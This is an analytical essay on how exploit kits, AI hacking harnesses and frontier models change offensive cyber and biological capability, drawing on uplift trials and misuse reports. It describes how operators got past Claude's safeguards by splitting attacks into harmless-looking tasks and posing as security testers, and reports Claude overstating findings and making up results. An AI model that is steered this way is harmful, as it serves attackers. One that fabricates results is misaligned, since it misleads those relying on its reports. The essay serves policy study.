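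In its November 2026 report, iVerify attributed about 75% of the spyware infections it detected to criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) gives the rate as 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans by ordinary consumers. People who scan their phones may be more worried or more careful than average, so the rate among all iPhone users could be higher or lower. The 75% figure also covers only infections that iVerify can detect, so it excludes any expensive spyware that nobody has found yet.

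### Why kits lose their value

An exploit depends on a particular flaw, and stops working on every device whose owner installs the fix. Coruna does not work on the latest version of iOS. Every flaw it used already had a fix when Google first saw the kit in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). Its users therefore relied on people who had not updated their devices, and there are evidently enough such people to make the kit useful. In March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three weeks to fix three of the flaws, one of which Apple had repaired in 2021.

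An old kit can still be profitable even when it rarely succeeds. If updates reduce its success rate from 10% to 0.1% and prices stay the same, the formula for the cost of an infection gives $3.50 per device, up from 3.5 cents. A spammer who makes a few cents from each device would lose money, but a thief who occasionally empties a cryptocurrency wallet could still profit, provided that visits are still about as cheap as they were in 2012.

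A spy agency usually wants information from particular people, so an exploit is no use to it once those people have updated their phones, even if many others have not. This probably explains part of Coruna's path from targeted spying to mass theft. As the exploits aged, they lost most of their value to spy agencies but kept some for criminals, who don't care whose phone they break into.

Attackers can extend a kit's life by adding exploits, but someone has to find those exploits first. Roshan and Stein found that MoldyRoost's code has separate branches for phones that Coruna and DarkSword cannot attack, including one for iOS 26.3. The code they recovered did not include the exploit files for that version, so it is unclear whether the criminals have a working exploit for it. In another campaign, 3,821 online casino sites sent older iPhones to the two kits but sent nothing to phones running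 iOS 26, according to ThreatRoundup's *3,821 Philippine Casino Sites Hide an iPhone Exploit Frame* (2026).

Defenders can make exploit kits lose their usefulness faster by getting people to update their phones, without arresting anyone or recovering the kits. At the end of November 2026, WhatsApp announced that it would require everyone on a vulnerable version of iOS to update over the following weeks. If that works, criminals will still have the kits but will be able to use them on fewer phones.

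### What a model can do that a kit cannot

Coruna stayed useful for years because its developers kept replacing exploits as Apple fixed the flaws. The criminals who got a copy received the exploits but not the developers. A model's weights and a good harness can do some of the developers' work, so a group that has both can still look for new flaws after software updates fix the old ones. Provos's workflow did this at a small scale when it found a new flaw with an open-weight model. A complete chain against an up-to-date iPhone is much harder because it needs several exploits that work together.

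Model weights probably lose value too, but more slowly than exploit kits and for a different reason. Defenders can run the same model over their own software and fix the flaws it finds. Attackers will then need a better model or more inference compute to find as many flaws in well-maintained programs, though neglected software will remain exposed.

An update may even help an attacker who has a model. By comparing a program before and after an update, an expert can often identify the flaw and write an exploit to use against people who have not yet installed the fix. Google has found an AI framework that does this without human input, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponizes Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Reports*, and Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that the framework has built exploits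 in real attacks. WannaCry's victims had almost two months to install Microsoft's fix before the attack. If AI can produce an exploit soon after each fix appears, organisations will have to install updates much faster to get the same protection.

How much it helps to restrict a strong model depends on the attacker's target. An attacker who will accept any outdated phone can already use Coruna, so the restriction does little to protect those phones. Coruna doesn't work on fully updated phones, so an attacker who must break into one may depend on a model or an expert to find a new flaw. Restricting the model can help in that case, unless the attacker can buy a new exploit instead.

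### Are AI harnesses the new kits?

The term "AI attack tools" covers two separate things. One is ordinary malicious software that a criminal writes with a model and then sells. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a seller with little apparent skill had used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it on internet forums for $400 to $1,200. Buyers don't need a model to use such software. It works like any older tool, and security companies can learn to recognise it in the same way.

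Some people release the harness itself, and users connect it to their own model. Security firms publish such software for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its network and report the weaknesses. Attackers can use the same software without the company's permission.

The security company ThreatBook, for example, offered CyberStrikeAI as an open-source testing tool. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports on its use against targets in Japan. ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version in November because attackers were abusing it. Copies that other people had already made remain accessible, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

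ARTEX, another AI hacking framework, seems to have spread further after GitHub removed it. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 of its control consoles exposed on the internet, and that 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after the removal. The removal did not stop people from getting the software. Whether it slowed the spread can't be determined from these figures, because nobody knows how many consoles would have appeared otherwise. A console is also not proof of an attack. The researchers counted internet addresses, and some of the consoles may belong to testers, curious programmers or one person who changed address several times.

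The evidence that these tools work for criminals as a group is stronger than the evidence that any one of them works well. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes widely available tools that help hackers get into corporate networks within hours. According to Arghire, Google has seen both state-backed and criminal groups use systems of several cooperating agents to speed up multi-stage attacks. Neither finding shows how often such attacks fail or how skilled the attackers were.

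These harnesses resemble the old kits in the ways that matter for control. A few people do the difficult design work, many others use it, and removing the original leaves the copies in place. But a harness can take an attack further. A kit like Blackhole broke in and installed whatever the customer supplied, while a harness can also search the network, look for passwords and choose the next machine. However, a kit's exploit takes little compute and works predictably on any device with the right flaw, whereas a harness may use hours of inference compute and find nothing.

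A harness may also be harder to make money from than an exploit kit. Blackhole's customers kept paying rent partly because they needed its author to supply new exploits. People with a copied harness depend less on its author because they can improve their results by connecting a better model, so an abandoned copy is more likely to stay useful. A harness can also add far more to a strong model than to a weak one, as in the earlier hypothetical table, so an attacker who downloads a free harness still has a good reason to look for the strongest model that will run in it.

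## Tacit knowledge and what AI gives to people without it

Someone can buy an exploit and use it without having the skill to write it, because the author's skill is built into the code. Laboratory skill is harder to copy because much of it is tacit knowledge, a term from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had trained as a chemist. He wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to explain how.

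### Lasers and nuclear weapons

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser from Canada. The design was public, but Collins reported in 1974 that no laboratory had got the laser working from written sources alone. The groups that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had built one, and contact with a go-between who had only read about it was not enough. For example, certain wires had to be short. Builders who copied a working machine kept them short without knowing why, but someone working from a circuit diagram could easily make them too long.

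Once somebody noticed the problem with the wires, anyone could write it down. Some knowledge is therefore tacit only because nobody has put it into words yet, and a model could pass it on once someone does. The rest, like the cyclist's balance, takes practice.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers they interviewed described years of apprenticeship. Computer simulations only approximated an explosion, so designers needed judgement to decide when to trust them. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if people stopped designing weapons for long enough, the skill could die out with the last designers, and a later generation would have to reinvent it. The first Soviet and British bombs took longer to develop than the first American one, even though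 Soviet spies had obtained American design data and British scientists had worked on the American project. But both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, so tacit knowledge explains only part of the delay.

In the 1960s, by contrast, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information, and they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. Nobody built it, so the experiment showed that newcomers could design a bomb but didn't test whether they could make one. Most tests of AI in biology also cover only the work that can be done on paper.

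### Weapons programmes that had the instructions

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that detailed instructions are not enough, using the best-known biological case, the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce it. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work with them. They then spent three more years adapting the process to the factory's equipment, people and surroundings, and the final weapon differed from the original. The factory that made the Soviet smallpox weapon also needed the designers on site.

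These were trained employees of a state that funded the work, and they did not have to hide from the police. A small secret group would start with much less training and money.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that tacit knowledge includes more than laboratory tips. Some of it belongs to one person, who may not know they have it, and some belongs to a team and disappears when the team splits up. An organisation's habits can help or stop people sharing what they know. Secret programmes tend to stop it because they divide up the work to avoid detection. Even the threat of an inspection or a police visit has led programmes to stop work, move equipment and destroy documents.

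In the book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of weapons programmes, examines the first laboratory synthesis of poliovirus, in 2002. She found that the work depended on practical skills that the published method did not convey. News reports had treated the synthesis as proof that anyone with a recipe could make a virus.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and members with graduate training, but its biological attacks failed. When it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have died. This failure is weaker evidence that tacit knowledge matters than the Soviet case, because someone with better information could have recognised the mistake without any manual skill.

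### Can an attacker buy or quickly learn the skill?

The main objection is that people can now buy much of what used to require tacit knowledge. Companies sell kits that reduce a delicate procedure to a few steps, machines that count cells automatically, and services that make or read DNA to order. In Teece's terms, this turns a scarce complement into a generic one. Harvard's Belfer Center expects language models and open-source tools to continue this process by substituting for knowledge that once took decades to acquire.

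Other skills may be easier to learn than the historical cases suggest. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, which Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak wrote for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, ranks laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Carrying out a whole protocol in the right order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Adapting a protocol to different equipment takes months to years, and diagnosing a kind of failure that nobody has documented takes years. Jia and colleagues argue that the literature on tacit knowledge is mostly about this last skill, whereas the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic ones. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter the international genetic engineering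 competition iGEM each year.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that nobody can buy the adaptation that took Stepnogorsk three years, and that someone without basic knowledge can't tell whether a model's advice is right. Turning an organism into a weapon also requires producing, stabilising, testing and delivering it, and each stage needs different skills and brings new chances of contamination.

The two sides are partly thinking of different attackers. The Soviet Union wanted a reliable weapon for its armed forces, while a small group might settle for much less. Historical programmes are a poor guide to how little would be enough for such a group. An experiment can at least measure how far a novice gets in a modern, well-equipped laboratory, with and without AI.

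### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest such experiment ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus, in this case a harmless one, from a known genetic sequence.

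The laboratory provided the equipment, but nobody taught participants how to use it. The instructions stated only the goal of each task, and participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

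The separate tasks looked a little better for AI, according to a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, only the difference in growing cells was significant. About 80% of the AI group succeeded at that task, against 63% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

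Hong and colleagues then split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps follow one another and a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of these models on novices in these conditions, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

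The team chose the trial's size by assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

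The successes also seem to have come from a small number of able people. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at those two tasks, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual rates were higher in both groups, as one would expect if the same people tended to do well at everything. There were nine successes in all, so the result would have changed noticeably if one or two such people had been in the other group.

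The trial gives some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks and without a teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. This supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, even though the trial had simplified some tasks and participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

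### How much was bad advice?

Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may convey sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text can, and that novices may not know what to ask. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, though those who uploaded more pictures did no better at growing cells.

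Rodriguez, Mak and Admans later studied the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found a simpler problem in the DNA task, where many participants had plans that could not have worked. The task required them to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way of joining them before they touched any equipment, and a model can in principle do all of this. The original analysis recorded 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 succeeded.

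Success at the task is the chance of having a workable plan times the chance of carrying it out:

29/77 × 12/29 ≈ 38% × 41% ≈ 16%.

If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan, and had been as skilled at the bench as the 29 who did have one, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. The others were probably less skilled, because people who picked out a good plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, wrong advice seems to have prevented a good share of the AI group's possible successes, and better models can correct that advice without teaching anyone manual skill. SecureBio and RAND researchers report in their reanalysis that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

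The timing of the trial therefore matters a great deal. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to an essay for METR by a researcher who helped run it, and four new frontier models came out during that time. The essay proposes running such trials every six months and using the results to check the much faster tests that developers run on each new model.

### Biology on paper, and a smaller laboratory trial

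Novices gained far more from AI when they could do the whole task at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of questions and computer exercises relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions for two months, alternating between AI and ordinary internet search. Another 47 with technical backgrounds and programming skills did the longer computer exercises, some with AI and some without. Overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

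Experts using the internet but not AI were also scored on four sets of tasks, and novices with AI beat them on three. This comparison favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The comparison between novices with and without AI avoids this time difference, but it involved a small group of people, all of whom knew whether they had AI.

On written tasks, the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. The novices ignored good answers, asked the wrong questions or failed to get the best from the models in other ways. Safeguards hindered them less than these mistakes did, since about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses.

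Both trials used models of about the same generation, so the difference between a fourfold gain and almost none comes largely from the type of task and how the trials measured success. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, compares the two results and similarly concludes that AI may add substantially more to digital analysis than to laboratory work.

Results from an earlier pilot at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, looked more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein, a common exercise that takes about three days. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made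 no difference, at least three of the four successes would still be in the AI group about 26% of the time by chance. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot is weak evidence of how far a novice would get alone.

Its observations are more useful than its numbers. In early sessions, an AI model that could talk and process video repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model didn't seem to have this problem, but some of its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

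### Novices and an agent on the same hacking tasks

From September 2025 to January 2026, RAND, an American research organisation, ran a similar trial in hacking for AISI (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). RAND gave 157 people three chains of hacking tasks and allowed half of the participants to use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, and the differences were generally not statistically significant.

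AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave novices basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work throughout. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the AI users had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those users needed three or more further messages to get past the refusal.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, running the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People had been given eight hours for the harder ones. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person intervened only when a program stopped responding.

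The models in this comparison were newer, had a harness that could run commands, and didn't need a novice to carry out their suggestions. AISI had found that models released from about November 2025 made much better use of long runs, so part of the improvement probably comes from the weights. RAND could separate these causes by giving the older models the same harness, or by giving novices Opus 4.6 as an ordinary chatbot. One model also took advantage of what another had left behind on a target, which made its task easier. But the cause hardly matters to someone who wants to attack a similar network today, because the newer models and the harness are both for sale.

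The challenges had no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues say future tests will need them, because tasks of this kind are becoming too easy for the results to show differences between models.

NeuroGrid, a public hacking contest, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, and that AI's advantage was greatest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite about the same contest, that experienced teams gained and less skilled ones did worse. Teams chose whether to use AI, and people who can set up an agent are probably better than average at hacking, so the contest can't show who gains more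 from AI.

### The keyboard and the bench

A novice using a chatbot has to describe the problem, recognise which part of the answer matters, carry it out and report what happened. Each step can lose information or introduce a mistake. In hacking, a harness can do all of these steps, which removes the risk that a person will leave out a crucial line of an error message.

No harness in these trials could do the same in the laboratory. The model received only what the novice typed or photographed, and a novice often doesn't know that a slightly odd colour is worth mentioning. Even when its advice was correct, someone had to carry it out by hand, and the result might not come until the next day.

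So the agent replaced the novice in RAND's second test but could not do so in the biology trials. That explanation also fits the evidence from Zhang and colleagues, since models working alone on written biology tasks often did better than novices using models. It also means the boundary doesn't fall neatly between hacking and biology, because some biology, such as designing a DNA sequence, is done at a keyboard, while some hacking involves physical work, such as breaking into a building to reach a computer.

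Automation could change what AI can give people without tacit knowledge. Some laboratories already use robots that accept instructions as code. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a benchmark, ABC-Bench, on which every AI agent tested beat the median expert at laboratory automation tasks. An agent that controls suitable robots can act and observe the results itself. It still needs those robots, someone to maintain them, and supplies, and these cost far more than the $20 RAND spent.

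### What newer tests add

More recent tests of the models themselves suggest that laboratory judgement is still difficult for them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence the scientists had at the time, and asked what experiment to run next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three agents scored between 18% and 30%.

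The grading criteria followed each laboratory's decisions, so an equally sensible alternative could have lost marks. Gamow Labs, which made the benchmark, is also looking for partners in this work. Still, the agents interpreted earlier experiments well but often chose the wrong next step. A one-sentence hint showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist might supply that hint without thinking, but a novice probably could not supply it.

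In November 2026 OpenAI published a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in reading raw laboratory data, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. It includes the failed experiments and ambiguous images that older tests, built from figures in scientific papers, may leave out. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but say it helps them less in the laboratory than at their desks.

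None of these tests measures what a novice could do in a laboratory with a late-2026 model. The reanalysis of the 2025 trial gives a reason to expect novices to do better than they did in the original trial, because the models' advice has improved. How much better depends on the success rate of people who already had a workable plan, which was 41% in the earlier calculation. If models now gave everyone such a plan but left that rate unchanged, about two and a half times as many people would complete the DNA task, while results on the other laboratory tasks might change much less.

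### Novices or people with training?

Most uplift trials study novices, partly because novices are easier to recruit and compare. Whether they are the right people to study depends on numbers and timing.

The argument from numbers is simple. In a group of n people, if a share w want to cause mass harm and each of those succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successful attackers is

n × w × p.

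Suppose one person in a million has harmful intentions. That would be 300 people in a country of 300 million, and 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with doctorates. The biologists would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed in causing harm for the two groups to be equally dangerous. The required ratio is lower for people with less advanced training. Twenty years of biology degrees at the 2022 American rate comes to about 2.6 million, which would include two or three people with harmful intentions. They would have to be about 115 times as likely to succeed as the general population, which is easier to believe when an untrained person's chance is close to zero.

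The calculation assumes that harmful intent is equally common in every group, and there are too few cases to check this. The FBI concluded that a senior American biodefence researcher carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, and Aum's biological work also involved people with scientific training.

The stronger reason to study trained people is that they will get useful help from a model before novices do, because they can spot a wrong answer and ask a good follow-up question. If governments wait for a trial to show that novices can complete a dangerous task, people with partial training may already have been able to do it for some time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes experts in the relevant field, who mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting, from experts in a neighbouring field, who can use AI to fill a gap in their knowledge. The second group may matter more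 because it is larger and already has the manual skill.

The little evidence on trained people comes mainly from tests of written planning. In a 2024 OpenAI study, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among 50 biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 points among 50 students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In RAND's hacking trial, the estimated gain was larger for novices. Both results may be right because the tasks differed in difficulty. Technical people could complete RAND's easiest chain without AI, so they had less to gain, whereas even an expert has plenty of room to improve when planning a difficult biological project. On RAND's harder chains, both groups lacked so much of what they needed that a chatbot made no visible difference.

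A laboratory trial with trained people would be harder to run, because two biologists with the same degree can have very different skills. One solution is to compare each person with themselves, by having them do two tasks of similar difficulty in random order, one with AI and one without. The METR essay says work on such designs should start now. It also warns that recruiting teams of experts and supervising research with dangerous uses would both be harder than anything in the 2025 trial.

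## People, infrastructure and organisation in real attacks

The trials in hacking and biology tested people one at a time, on tasks that others had chosen and set up. Real attackers have to pick their own targets, find servers to attack from and know what to do once they break in. More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command for such work. But according to Nakayama's (2023) review of *No shortcuts*, a book by the security researcher Max Smeets, only a handful of states carry out operations, including China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

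### Five things a state cyber force needs

Smeets (2022) writes in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* that a cyber force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organisational structure, and he considers people the most important.

People matter partly because the other inputs depend on them. Somebody has to find the flaws, write and test the tools, and keep the servers running. Many of the people a state needs aren't technical. Front-line staff register accounts and buy tools from private companies, analysts who know the country predict how people in the target network will react, and lawyers check the plans. Strategists decide what an operation is for. Smeets points out that the United States could wipe an Iranian oil company's servers with flawless code and still not change Iranian foreign policy. The organisation has to bring these people together, and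 a bad structure can raise the risk of exposure by mixing military work with spying.

Smeets thinks people exaggerate the importance of zero-days, because attackers have other ways in. Rob Joyce, who then ran the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, said of large networks that "persistence and focus will get you in" without zero-days. Flaws that the software's maker knows about can be just as useful while victims wait for a fix or put off installing it. Makers of industrial control software took an average of 150 days to produce a fix.

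Infrastructure includes the web domains, email addresses and servers that attackers use during an operation and usually abandon if it fails. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on this infrastructure for its attacks on people involved in the 2016 US election. A serious cyber force also keeps maps of foreign networks and a range to practise on. The British agency GCHQ has a database of computers belonging to engineers and system administrators around the world, because those people have access to other people's data.

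Some of this list applies only to states. Criminals don't need lawyers, and they can succeed without changing a country's foreign policy. An attacker that can get finished exploits, as Coruna's later users did, also doesn't need to employ people to write them. Smeets also wrote before AI agents could register domains, map networks or read stolen documents in a foreign language, all of which he counts as work for people.

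### What Stuxnet needed besides exploits

Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known digital attack on a physical target. It used several zero-days to spread through Windows computers, but to damage the centrifuges, the attackers also had to know which controllers ran them, how to make the machines fail, and how to keep the staff from noticing. Smeets recounts that a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic helped the United States and Israel collect some of this information, which they used to update and install the program.

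Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, argues that Stuxnet contradicts the view that hacking lets weak states threaten strong ones. Turning an exploit into a weapon was so complicated that it favoured attackers who were already powerful, and even they faced considerable technical and social uncertainty. Lindsay therefore considers attack harder and defence more feasible than people generally think.

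In terms of the earlier formulas, the exploit and knowledge of the target are complements. If the attackers have a 90% chance of getting into the plant but only a 10% chance of damaging the machines once inside, they succeed 9% of the time. A perfect exploit would raise that to just 10%.

But Natanz was an unusually difficult target. Long (2017) argues that the balance between attack and defence in such operations varies with the target, and attacking a company's customer database takes far less preparation than attacking a centrifuge. Whether Lindsay's argument applies to AI-assisted attacks therefore depends partly on what the attackers want and partly on whether a model can learn about the target during the attack.

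### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes the operation in enough detail to compare it with Smeets's list.

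Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. It mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operators spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack.

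The group mostly used open-source software for testing networks, such as scanners and password crackers, and developed little malware of its own. Its custom work went into a harness that connected these tools to Claude, split the attack into small tasks and kept track of progress. Each task looked harmless by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences.

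People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. Anthropic found signs that the group then handed its access to other teams for longer operations, which is the kind of organisation Smeets has in mind.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The long run of suspicious activity also exposed the group to Anthropic, which banned the group's accounts as it found them over the next ten days.

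The 80 to 90% estimate measures the model's share of the work, which can differ from its contribution to the result because a five-minute human decision can determine whether hours of the model's work produce anything useful. The estimate also seems to leave out the time people spent building the harness.

The state-sponsored group could have replaced its scanners and password crackers with many free substitutes. It could probably have replaced Claude with another model or more hackers, though it would have worked more slowly or attacked fewer targets at once. It would have had more trouble replacing the people who knew what the Chinese state wanted and could use the stolen data. Claude mainly supplied this group with labour. A smaller group without the staff to do that work might depend on the model much more.

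Although it sells models, Anthropic draws a conclusion close to Fort's, that hacking capability increasingly comes from coordinating common tools. But the same harness would have achieved little with a model that could not write exploits or keep track of a network, so the campaign cannot show that the harness mattered more than the model.

### How typical was it?

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop malware or other attack capabilities. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Most of these attackers used AI to prepare attacks, and either did the later steps without it or never reached them.

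Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100, although it used 30 known attack techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk accounts. The group stood out because it used a harness that linked the techniques into a complete operation.

They also found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (r = 0.28). Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in the other components that skill accounts for, roughly 8%. The score adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm, and Guru and colleagues say that it does not predict success. An attacker can score highly for asking Claude to do something dangerous that then fails, so the weak correlation does not mean that skill hardly affects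 whether attacks succeed.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. Requests also shifted from building malware towards searching for accounts and copying data, which suggests that attackers were increasingly using the model inside networks they had already entered.

### Smaller groups and lone attackers

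Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, contains stronger evidence against Smeets's ranking. In one case, a French-speaking activist working alone spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist used stolen API keys, which let software use a model and bill the keys' owner. Claude helped the activist develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records, some containing people's political opinions, from a campaign management platform.

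A group in the Chinese city of Changsha, including two undergraduates, built a workflow that searched network equipment for new flaws around the clock. It produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month, and the group confirmed some of the discoveries in its own laboratory. A state agency would once have needed experienced staff for this. But the students weren't novices. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another.

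Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters usually began with stolen passwords or access codes, much as Joyce had described. In one case they used a single developer's stolen access code to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic reports that the criminals often did not understand the networks they were in and left the details to the AI.

That last observation weakens Lindsay's argument as it applies to this type of target. The criminals did not need to study each network beforehand, because a model could explore it and work out where the valuable data was. This probably works well for cloud services, because many companies set them up in similar ways and their makers publish instructions. A model would find it much harder to learn by exploration how a particular factory's machines fail, and a mistake there could stop the machines and reveal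 the attack.

Infrastructure has also become easier to get. A Russian espionage group used AI workflows to register domains, set up phishing servers and check whether security products could detect its malware. If one did, agents rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. People stepped in mainly to change the instructions. Anthropic says this process can, in theory, change malware faster than defenders who rely on recognising known malware can respond, but gives no figures for how often that happened. The group still needed to know which Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers were worth spying on, and it used the leaked iPhone kit DarkSword as well as its own tools.

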